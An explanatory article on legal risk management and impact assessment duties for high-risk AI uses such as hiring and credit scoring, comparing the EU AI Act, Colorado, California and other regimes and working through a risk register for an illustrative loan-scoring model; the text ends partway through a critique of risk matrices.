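# Risk management duties for high-risk AI uses, and how outside experts can check impact assessments

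## What a high-risk use is and what an impact assessment is for

Risk management duties for high-risk AI are legal obligations on organisations that build or use AI systems in areas such as hiring, credit, health care and public benefits. These organisations must look for ways a system could harm people, reduce the risks they find, and document the work. Much of this documentation takes the form of an impact assessment, normally written before deployment, which describes whom a system may affect, how, and what the organisation will do about it. The best-known law on high-risk AI is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. After an amendment in July 2026, its rules for hiring tools and other stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

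### Who is involved

Suppose a retail chain receives 3,000 applications for 50 shop jobs. It buys software that scores each CV and shows recruiters a ranked list. The firm that developed and sells the software is the provider. The retailer, which uses it in its own work, is the deployer. The legal definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* are a little wider. A firm that commissions a system and markets it under its own name is also a provider, even if it gives the system away. A retailer that built a ranking tool for itself would be both provider and deployer.

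The applicants are the people the ranking affects, and they have no contract with the provider and no say in the purchase. The regulator, which the Act calls a market surveillance authority, is the national body that enforces the rules. An outside reviewer is a person or body that examines the assessment but had no part in building, buying or running the system.

These parties know different things. The provider knows what data it trained the software on and what tests it ran. The retailer knows who applies for its jobs and whether its recruiters ever read past the first page of the list. An applicant may know that a gap in her CV was a year of cancer treatment. The regulator and the outside reviewer start with none of this information and depend heavily on what the others write down.

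### Why the duty follows the use

A high-risk use is a use of AI that a law subjects to stricter duties because errors can seriously harm people's safety, rights or livelihood. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples including CV-sorting software, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, exam scoring, and safety components in transport. *Recital 57* in the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies including recruitment by its effect on "future career prospects, livelihoods of those persons and workers' rights". In FRA (2025), the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency also attributes the danger to decisions about matters such as who receives benefits or asylum.

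None of these reasons depends on a particular kind of software. The examples in the European Commission's *Employment* guidance show that the same technique can be high-risk in one use and not in another. An employment agency's tool that compares jobseekers with vacancies and ranks the matches for its caseworkers is high-risk. A tool that ranks vacancies against a candidate's CV, run by the candidate and shown only to the candidate, falls outside the employment category. A system that only extracts information from CVs and files it in a searchable database is within the category but exempt, because it performs a narrow task without much influence on who gets the job. Interview scheduling is exempt for a similar reason. The retailer's software is not exempt, because the Commission classes tools that score and rank applicants as high-risk even where recruiters can override them, since the ranking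 is still a main input to the decision.

Lawmakers would have found it hard to list technologies instead. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) points out that a broad definition of an automated system would require a public agency to assess the spell-checker an official uses on meeting notes, while a narrow one might miss the system that decides which school a child attends. The paper also argues that an assessment should cover more than the code. Bias can enter when someone designs or trains a tool, and again when a judge, a police officer or a recruiter interprets its output. For example, applicants to two employers with identical ranking software could face quite different risks if one employer interviews the top ten names and the other uses the list to find people its recruiters had overlooked.

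When duties depend on a system's use, somebody must decide what that use is. Under the Act, this depends heavily on the "intended purpose", which the provider specifies. The definition covers sales material and promotional statements as well as the manual, so a provider cannot easily advertise a system for ranking candidates while documenting it as one that only stores their records. Some cases are still borderline, such as a CV database that returns search results in order of fit and so resembles a ranking tool. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give non-exhaustive worked examples for such cases.

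### Risk management, impact assessment, conformity assessment and audit

People use these four terms loosely, and often interchangeably. They name different activities, with different people responsible.

| Activity | Who does it | When | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Mainly the provider; the deployer for its own use | Throughout the system's life | A running record of risks, measures and what remains |
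| Impact assessment | Usually the organisation that wants to use the system | Before deployment, with later updates | A written account of whom the system may affect, how, and the planned response |
| Conformity assessment | The provider, in some cases with a notified body | Before sale, and again after a substantial change | A declaration that the product meets legal requirements, and the CE marking |
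| Audit | Internal staff, a hired firm, a regulator or independent researchers | Usually once the system is running | A finding against stated criteria |

The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A risk management system is a continuing process of finding, estimating, reducing and monitoring risks. The provider in the retail case might discover that its software gives lower scores to people with gaps in employment, which hurts parents and people who have been ill. It could then remove gaps from the score, but part of the effect may persist because total years of experience partly reflect those gaps. The risk that remains after the chosen measures is the residual risk, and someone has to decide whether it is acceptable.

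An impact assessment starts from the people affected. The retailer would ask who applies for its shop jobs, how a wrongly low rank harms them, and how they could find out and object. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) quotes the International Association for Impact Assessment's definition, which places the assessment at a point when the organisation can still change or abandon its plan. If the retailer writes its assessment after signing a three-year contract, it may still learn something useful, but it has given up most of its freedom to act.

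Conformity assessment checks a product against a list of legal requirements. The provider normally carries it out, but for some systems this is done by a notified body, a third-party organisation that an EU state has designated for the purpose. The CE marking on the ranking software means that the provider considers those requirements met. It does not show what happens when this particular retailer invites only the top 20 names to interview.

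An audit examines a system or organisation against stated criteria and ends in a finding. *Examining the Black Box*, a guide from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, explains that two professions use the word differently. Computer scientists took it from social science, where researchers send employers identical applications under different names and compare the replies. An audit in that sense tests one hypothesis, for example that a system favours men, and often looks only at inputs and outputs. In ordinary business usage, an audit is a broad check of compliance, like a financial audit, and it needs the organisation's cooperation or the legal power to compel it. A test of a single hypothesis that finds no difference between men and women does not show whether the same software disadvantages older or disabled applicants.

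Much therefore depends on the criteria. A criterion is a stated test that specifies a kind of evidence and a threshold, so that two people can check whether it is met. "The system treats applicants fairly" is not a criterion because it specifies neither. A usable criterion might rely on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. Suppose that over a year the software puts forward 60 of 200 men (30%) and 33 of 150 women (22%). The impact ratio for women is 0.22 / 0.30, or about 0.73, so the software fails if the criterion requires every group's ratio for the year to be at least 0.8. Anyone with the records would reach the same result, though they might still disagree about whether 0.8 is the right threshold or whether the ratio captures the harm that matters.

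### Reviewers, reliability and validity

Reviews also differ in how independent the reviewer is. In a first-party review, the organisation checks its own work. In a second-party review, someone with a direct interest does the checking, as when the retailer tests the provider's software before buying it. In a third-party review, the reviewer is independent of both. Usage varies in the common case where the provider hires and pays a consultancy. Certification bodies usually call this third-party review, while some writers on algorithm audits call it second-party because of the contract. A reader can learn more from who chose the reviewer, who paid, and who could stop publication than from the label.

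*Assembling Accountability*, a study by the New York research institute Data & Society, uses a definition from the scholar Mark Bovens to explain why impact assessments need outsiders. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. When a company audits itself voluntarily, it is both actor and forum. The study expects technical tests by insiders to make up most of any assessment, but argues that they do not amount to accountability until someone else can question the result. By that standard, hiring an outside reviewer is also insufficient if nobody has to respond to the reviewer's findings.

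Agreement among reviewers can show that their assessments are reliable without showing that they are valid. Reliability is the degree to which different assessors reach the same result on the same material. Validity is the degree to which an assessment measures or predicts what it claims to. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is reliable but not valid, and repeated weighing will not reveal the fault. Similarly, five reviewers may all approve the retailer's file and miss the same problem if the file leaves out the applicants whom the software rejected. Unreliability is also harmful, because if one competent reviewer passes a file and another fails it, the verdict a company receives depends on whom it happened to hire.

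### From environmental statements to 38 templates

Impact assessment predates AI regulation by half a century. The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to set out the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. Litigation, legislation and research gradually widened the list of effects from pollution and lost habitat to traffic and how fairly burdens fall on neighbourhoods. Reisman and colleagues credit the process with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values, but concede that it has by no means solved environmental degradation. They also cite a highway assessment in Corpus Christi, Texas, that failed to anticipate that the road would further cut off a historically Black neighbourhood, where residents won a settlement worth millions of dollars.

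Privacy impact assessments came next. A US law of 2002 requires federal agencies to assess systems that handle personal information and to publish the results. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, extended a similar duty to private companies, but it does not generally require them to publish their assessments or have outside researchers review them.

Those two omissions were the starting point for the AI Now Institute, the New York research centre that published the paper by Reisman and colleagues in April 2018. They proposed that a public agency should do five things:

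- assess its own existing and planned automated decision systems for effects on fairness, justice and bias;
- plan how outside researchers will get access to them;
- publish its definition of such a system, the systems themselves and the assessments before acquiring anything new;
- invite public comment;
- give people a way to challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use.

The details were meant to prevent specific ways of evading scrutiny. The assessment had to cover systems however the agency obtained them, because the data company Palantir had given its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. Vendors would have to waive trade secrecy over test results and other information needed for accountability. Agencies would renew assessments regularly, for instance every two years. The proposal included a right of challenge because, without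 oversight, the exercise could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget". It was less definite about funding. It warned that unpaid outside auditing would burden researchers and communities, and that in-house auditors might be swayed by their clients' incentives. It suggested remedies including a publicly funded oversight body and a fund to pay external auditors.

The proposal was also written for government. A city agency answers to voters and, in many places, is subject to public records law. A retailer choosing recruitment software isn't accountable to the public in the same way, so a law that applies the idea to companies has to specify who will hold them accountable instead.

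Many more templates appeared in the following years. Stahl and colleagues searched four academic databases and three web search engines, wrote to 242 organisations, and by September 2021 had gathered 181 documents. Of these, 38 were AI impact assessment methods with practical instructions. Academic institutions wrote 16 of them, public bodies 9, civil society organisations 5, companies or industry bodies 5, and standards or professional bodies 3. They ranged from short blog posts to elaborate spreadsheets. Most were built around a questionnaire or checklist, and many called for consulting affected groups. They covered human rights most often and environmental effects rarely, and only one distinguished short-, medium- and long-term risks. Some used numerical scores, which Stahl and colleagues warn can be highly subjective. Few mentioned any penalty for failing to do an assessment. Stahl and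 colleagues also raise the possibility that companies will use assessments for "ethics washing", a display of concern meant to deflect regulation.

The review also contains a small example of reliability. Before the main analysis, team members labelled passages in two well-known documents, and the team compared their labels with the lead coder's. Agreement ranged from 0.65 to 0.79 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is respectable agreement about what the documents contain, but it is not evidence that any of the 38 methods predicts harm, which the review did not set out to test.

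### What a reader may believe

Stahl and colleagues conclude that AI impact assessments are best understood as a way to stimulate reflection and discussion. Reliability hardly matters for that purpose, because a manager at the retailer benefits from thinking harder about the ranking software even if a colleague would have filled in the form differently. Reliability matters more when the law requires the assessment. A regulator may then treat it as evidence, the retailer may rely on it when deciding to buy, and an applicant may hear that experts have reviewed the tool that rejected her.

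A completed and reviewed assessment could support several conclusions, and each needs its own evidence. The weakest is that the organisation did the paperwork. Others are that the file accurately describes the software now in use, or that another competent reviewer would have reached the same verdict. The strongest is that the software is less likely to harm the people it ranks. Evidence for this last conclusion is the hardest to get, because the retailer writes its assessment before the software has ranked any of its job applicants.

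## Which duties apply to a company today

A company can identify its duties by checking, in order, where it uses the system, what decision the system feeds into, whether the company is the provider or the deployer, and when the duty starts. As of December 2026, the start date often settles the question, because the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses do not bind anyone yet and Colorado repealed its impact assessment duty before it took effect. Privacy law is the source of most written assessments that companies in Europe and the United States must already complete.

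### Which country's law applies

The AI Act also applies to companies outside Europe. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act, shows that the Act covers providers anywhere that sell into the EU, deployers based in the EU, and companies elsewhere if someone uses the system's output in the EU. For example, it would cover a recruitment agency in Denver that uses AI to rank candidates for a shop in Lisbon.

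The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) protects job applicants who live in the state and anyone else whose access to an opportunity in Colorado depends on a decision by a company doing business there. If the retailer has shops in both Lisbon and Denver, one ranking tool can bring it under two laws that define the regulated use differently and take effect eleven months apart.

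### How the AI Act classes a use as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it is part of. Annex III lists the high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The list includes credit scoring but not fraud detection, and pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance. The employment entry covers recruitment and also software that allocates tasks according to a worker's behaviour or personal traits, so a retailer that uses no software for hiring could still have a high-risk system in its shift planner.

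Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm because it does only a limited job. That job may be to perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, find departures from earlier decisions, or prepare for someone else's assessment. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as performance at work. Most software that scores individual applicants therefore doesn't qualify, even if the vendor describes its role as limited.

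The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies for the exemption. Once the rules apply, it will have to write down its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission wanted to abolish the registration, but Parliament and the Council kept it with a shorter form. A buyer can therefore ask a vendor that claims the exemption for its written reasoning and its registration.

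The test for products has two parts. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and that law must require a third party to check the product. These laws cover products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or ordinary quality control does not count unless its failure would endanger someone. For example, a program that decides where an empty lift waits would probably not be a safety component, but one that stops the doors closing on a passenger would be.

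The amendment also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Provider or deployer

Most of the work falls on the provider, which owes the risk management, the technical documentation and the conformity assessment.

Article 26 sets out a shorter list of duties for the deployer. The retailer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. If the retailer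 has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or rights even when used correctly, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority.

The Act does not require this retailer to write an impact assessment. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers, although hiring is a high-risk use.

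A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. If the retailer replaces its specialist software with a general-purpose chatbot set up to rank CVs, it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose and takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The chatbot's developer would have to help with documentation and technical access unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so the retailer should read the terms of use first.

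### When the duties start

The European Union's rules for Annex III uses were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, the Council gave the amendment its final approval on 29 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the amendment's preamble, the rules were delayed mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were also being set up late.

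The high-risk rules will apply to a system that reached the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The first sale of a given type and model sets the date, so a vendor could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling identical copies indefinitely without meeting the new requirements. Few vendors leave software unchanged for years, however, and much will depend on which updates count as significant. A buyer in 2028 should ask when the vendor first sold the model and what has changed since. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

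### Who checks the system before sale

The provider checks its own product in every Annex III area except biometrics, including hiring, credit, education and benefits. Article 43(2) puts these systems under an internal control procedure "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". Under Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It also examines its technical documentation to see whether the product complies, and confirms that the design process and later monitoring match the documentation. It then issues a declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility. An authority can ask for the documentation, but no outsider has to read it before the software goes on sale.

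Biometric systems, such as software that identifies faces in a crowd, are the exception. Their provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where they exist, the Commission's common specifications. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a product that meets them is presumed to comply with the law. A provider that cannot rely on either must go to a notified body, and most biometric providers are in this position while the standards are missing.

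Under Annex VII, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a notified body can access the training and test data where it needs them, demand further tests or run its own, and access the trained model if other means have failed. It also carries out periodic audits, and its certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years. The Commission can extend notified body assessment to hiring, credit and the remaining Annex III uses, but must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

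AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the product's own law. This often involves a notified body, but some of these laws let a manufacturer check its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. The amendment clarifies that a manufacturer keeps this option when it adds high-risk AI, but the standards it applies must also cover the AI requirements.

A buyer who sees the CE marking on a hiring tool in 2028 should assume that only the vendor has checked it, unless the vendor can show a report from an outside assessor.

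### What already binds companies in Europe

Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. One of its examples is systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Using software to rank 3,000 job applicants would normally qualify.

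The duty falls on the retailer as the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. It must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to applicants and set out measures to address those risks. It must seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one. If a high risk would remain despite the measures, it must also consult the data protection authority before the processing starts.

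The AI Act will make this assessment easier to write, because Article 26 requires deployers to use the information that providers must supply with a high-risk system. Until December 2027, the retailer has to get that information by contract, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs.

Some parts of the AI Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned certain practices, including most attempts to infer workers' emotions, which affects some video-interview software. Providers and deployers must take measures to develop their staff's understanding of AI. According to Cooley, the transparency rules, including disclosure for chatbots, kept their start date of 2 August 2026. None of these duties involves an impact assessment.

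### Colorado's two laws

Colorado was the first US state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI, and it replaced that law before any company had to comply. The first law would have required developers (roughly, providers) and deployers to use reasonable care to guard against algorithmic discrimination, according to its official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A deployer would have been legally presumed to have used reasonable care if it met a list of requirements. It had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment and review each system every year for discrimination. It also had to give people notice, a chance to correct their data and an appeal, and to report any discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it.

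The assessment was annual, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* explains that the programme had to be reasonable for the company's size, the system's uses and the sensitivity of the data. A deployer could hire a third party to do the assessment or do it itself.

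Governor Jared Polis signed the law on 17 May 2024. Almost immediately, he joined its sponsor and the attorney general in a letter promising to change it (The Colorado Sun, 2026). Businesses and consumer advocates failed to agree on a new text in the 2025 session and again that August, and the legislature moved the start date from February to June 2026. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's statement *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the suit alleged violations of free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department moved to intervene. The attorney general agreed not to enforce the law while the court considered the case.

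A working group that Polis had formed produced the framework for a replacement law. The replacement passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* compares the two laws in a table. Under governance, the table lists impact assessments and risk management programmes for the old law and "None" for the new one.

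The new law applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that "materially influences" decisions about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out the main duties. Developers must give deployers documentation on intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and human review. Deployers must tell people that the technology is in use and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, explain its role in plain language. The person can then ask for the data, correct factual errors and request a human review. Developers and deployers must both keep records for at least three years.

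Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) lists the legal requirements for the retailer's review of a rejected applicant in Denver. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the relevant evidence, and may not simply defer to the software. But the retailer owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the applicant's right to correct data does not cover the score itself. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law, with liability divided between developer and deployer according to fault.

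Supporters of the change mainly cited cost and complexity. Polis had objected to a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the first law, and its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News that it had been "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). In The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*, the chair of the Colorado Technology Association's board says the new version is more workable and better reflects the difference between developers and deployers.

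Several groups told the same outlet that the bill did not do enough, though they did not oppose it. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told the Miami Herald that the bill "puts it more on the individual". Companies would no longer have to make sure systems were free of risk before using them. Instead, people would learn about the system and have some ability to correct a bad decision.

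Hall's objection has practical force because a rejected applicant can correct a wrong employment date, but she cannot see that the software puts women forward at 73% of the rate for men. Someone with every applicant's records has to calculate that, and the new law does not require the retailer to do it. But the old duty never took effect, so nobody knows how many discriminatory systems its assessments would have caught or how much the assessments would have cost.

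Some details were still undecided in the autumn. The attorney general's first draft of the rules, in August, offered a lower and a higher threshold for deciding when a tool's influence is more than trivial (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*). An interim draft on 6 October came with a statement that early enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that such a statement is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

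The xAI case could also have delayed the law, because the court's order on enforcement covered any replacement passed in the same session. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the compliance date for companies.

### California and South Korea

California requires more written analysis than Colorado now does. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, a business must complete a risk assessment before it begins certain risky uses of personal data, including the use of automated technology for significant decisions about employment, lending, housing, education or health care. The duty began on 1 January 2026, but the business has until 31 December 2027 to assess activities that started before then and have continued. The business must weigh the benefits against the harm to people's privacy and describe its safeguards. By 1 April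 2028, a senior manager must send the agency summary information and an attestation covering the first two years' assessments. The business may involve outsiders in an assessment but does not have to.

California's rules on notice, opting out and access to information about automated decisions start on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the two states' thresholds differ greatly. California's rules cover only businesses that meet the size or data-trading tests in its privacy law, and only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If the retailer's recruiters understand the ranking, consider other information and have the authority to depart from it, the tool may fall outside California's definition. Colorado's law would probably still cover the tool, because it applies to tools that only influence the decision.

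South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, so its duties for "high-impact" AI came into force well before the EU's. The category includes hiring, loan screening, health care and several public services. Companies that develop such AI, or offer products and services built on it, must have a risk management plan, protect users, provide for human supervision and keep documentation. The duty to assess impacts is weaker, as companies need only make an effort to assess effects on fundamental rights beforehand. Public bodies are to favour products that have been assessed. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

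### Banks and medical devices

Regulators supervised banks and device makers long before these laws, and lawmakers have mostly tried to avoid duplicating that supervision. Under the AI Act, a bank that follows EU financial rules on internal governance automatically meets the deployer's general duty to monitor a high-risk system. It must still carry out the fundamental rights assessment when it scores people's credit.

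In the United States, federal law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons, whether or not software made the decision. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Colorado may let creditors adapt these existing notices instead of sending a second one. Bank supervisors also issue guidance on the risks of using models. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, which shaped much of the industry's practice, called for validation by people who had not built the model, though they could be bank employees. Supervisors can revise guidance without new legislation, so a bank needs to work from its own supervisor's current version.

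Medical devices undergo more outside checking than hiring or credit tools. EU device law requires a notified body to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and from August 2028 that assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements. In the United States, many AI devices need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. Colorado's new law exempts FDA-regulated devices from most of its requirements and largely exempts health care organisations covered by the federal health privacy law. A hospital's rota or recruitment software is not a medical device, so the hospital has to classify it separately.

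### Laws on the largest AI developers

California, New York and Illinois also have laws that apply based on how powerful a model is and how large its developer is, regardless of what customers use the model for. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws start on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives New York's threshold as more than $500 million in annual revenue. These laws deal mainly with published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes as the first such requirement in any state. 葉 contrasts this focus on upstream companies with Colorado's focus on what happens downstream. The three laws place no duties on the retailer, even if its ranking tool runs on one of these models,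 and an audit of the model's developer would not show how the tool treats the retailer's applicants.

### The duties side by side

The table shows which duties apply as of December 2026. It includes New York City's hiring law, which requires a yearly bias audit, because this is one of the few rules on a particular AI use that require a company to bring in someone from outside.

| Duty | Who owes it | Date in force | Must an outsider check it? |
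|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR data protection impact assessment | The controller, usually the deployer | 25 May 2018 | No, but the controller must consult the authority if a high risk would remain |
| AI Act risk management and conformity assessment: stand-alone uses except biometrics | Provider | 2 December 2027 | No |
| The same duties: biometrics | Provider | 2 December 2027 | Yes, unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications |
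| The same duties: AI in regulated products | Provider, often the product's manufacturer | 2 August 2028 | Depends on the product law; yes for most diagnostic software |
| AI Act oversight, monitoring, logs and notice | Deployer | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses; 2 August 2028 for products | No |
| AI Act fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 | No |
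| Colorado technical documentation | Developer | 1 January 2027 | No |
| Colorado notice, correction and human review | Deployer | 1 January 2027 | No |
| California privacy risk assessment | Businesses under the state's privacy law | 1 January 2026; older activities by 31 December 2027 | No |
| California notice, opt-out and access for automated decisions | Businesses under the state's privacy law | 1 January 2027 | No |
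| South Korean duties for high-impact AI | Companies that develop the AI or offer products and services built on it | 22 January 2026 | No |
| New York City bias audit of hiring tools | Employers and employment agencies | Enforced since July 2023 | Yes, every year |
| Illinois audit of large AI developers | The largest developers, whatever the use | Audits from 2028 | Yes, every year |

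## Running the risk management process

Article 9 of the AI Act describes risk management as a loop. The provider identifies a system's risks, estimates them, chooses measures, tests the system, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and revises its conclusions as data comes in from use. The article does not take effect until December 2027, but companies anywhere can already use it as a template. Other articles in the same chapter set requirements for data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. A system could meet all of those requirements and still harm people, so Article 9 requires the provider to look for the risks they leave.

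To illustrate the steps, suppose a provider sells a model that scores applicants for personal loans, and a lender uses it on 100,000 applications a year. About 20,000 of these come from people with thin files, meaning short or empty credit histories. They include young adults, recent migrants and people who have always paid in cash. All figures for this model are invented.

### Finding and estimating the risks

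Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider starts with the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when the lender uses the model as intended. A credit model can disadvantage some groups, expose private data, or approve loans that people can't repay. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups.

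CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from two European standards bodies, distinguishes between a hazard, a risk scenario, a hazardous situation and a harm. In the credit case, the hazard might be that the model was trained on very few people with little credit history. The risk scenario is that a recent migrant with a steady job applies for a loan, and the hazardous situation is that her score falls below the lender's cut-off. The harm is that she goes without the loan or borrows elsewhere at a higher price. Writing out all four is useful because the provider may be able to intervene at more than one point.

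Article 9(3) limits the provider's risk management process to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If the lender charges everyone excessive interest, that risk falls outside the provider's process and the lender has to deal with it.

The next step is to estimate the risks. A simple estimate multiplies the number of applications by the error rate. If the model rejects 10% of the 20,000 thin-file applicants each year even though they would have repaid, that is 2,000 wrong rejections. If the rate for the other 80,000 applicants is 3%, that adds 2,400. The overall error rate of 4.4% doesn't show that thin-file applicants are more than three times as likely as others to be wrongly rejected.

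The 10% is hard to measure because people who are refused a loan never get the chance to repay it. The provider can look at rejected applicants who borrowed elsewhere, but other lenders chose those people, who may be better risks than the rest. Alternatively, a lender can approve a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off and see who repays, but this costs money. In a good file, the provider explains which method it used and which way that method might skew the result.

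The estimate must also cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which can be intentional or unintentional, according to the notes in CEN-CENELEC's draft. A lender might run the model on sole traders' business loans, though nobody has tested it on them. It might also let the score alone decide every case, although the manual describes it as one input among several. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, notes that in the 2023 Schufa case the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as a "decision" under data protection law if it determines the outcome. A provider therefore can't dismiss the risk by pointing out that the lender formally makes the decision.

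Article 9 is slightly unclear about which risks providers must address. Article 9(2)(d) calls for measures against the risks of intended use, but paragraph 5 calls for reducing any risk evaluated under paragraph 2, including the risks of misuse. A prudent provider will take measures against both kinds of risk.

A short register for the credit model might look like this.

| Risk (invented figures) | People affected per year, before measures | Measure | Residual figure | Release stops if |
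|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model rejects thin-file applicants who would have repaid | 20,000 × 10% = 2,000 | Add rent payment records to the score | 20,000 × 6% = 1,200 | Tests cannot rule out an error rate above 8% (1,600 people) |
| The model scores an applicant on someone else's records | 100,000 × 0.2% = 200 | Match records on birth date and past addresses as well as name | 100,000 × 0.05% = 50 | Tests cannot rule out a rate above 0.1% (100 people) |
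| The lender uses the model on sole traders' business loans | 5,000 × 12% = 600 | Make the software refuse business applications | 250 × 12% = 30 | More than 500 of 5,000 trial applications get through |

A working register would also record the evidence for each figure, the person responsible and the date of the next review.

### Scores in place of counts

Many risk registers contain no counts and instead use a risk matrix, whose arithmetic is unsound. The team rates each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and severity, multiplies the two ratings, and colours the result green, amber or red.

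Suppose likelihood 3 means a problem affects between 0.1% and 1% of applications, and likelihood 4 means between 1% and 10%. Wrong rejection of thin-file applicants affects 2,000 in 100,000, or 2%, so its likelihood is 4. Mixed-up records affect 0.2%, so their likelihood is 3. The team rates a wrong rejection as severity 2 because it costs the applicant about €500 in more expensive credit. It rates a mix-up as severity 3 because it takes months to sort out and costs about €2,000.

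Wrong rejections cost applicants 2,000 × €500 = €1 million a year, and mixed-up records cost them 200 × €2,000 = €400,000. But the matrix ranks the mix-ups first, scoring them 3 × 3 = 9 against 4 × 2 = 8 for wrong rejections. The ranking is wrong because the ratings are ordinal, which means they show which level is higher but not by how much. A step from 3 to 4 on this likelihood scale can mean ten times as many people, but the multiplication treats it as an increase of a third.

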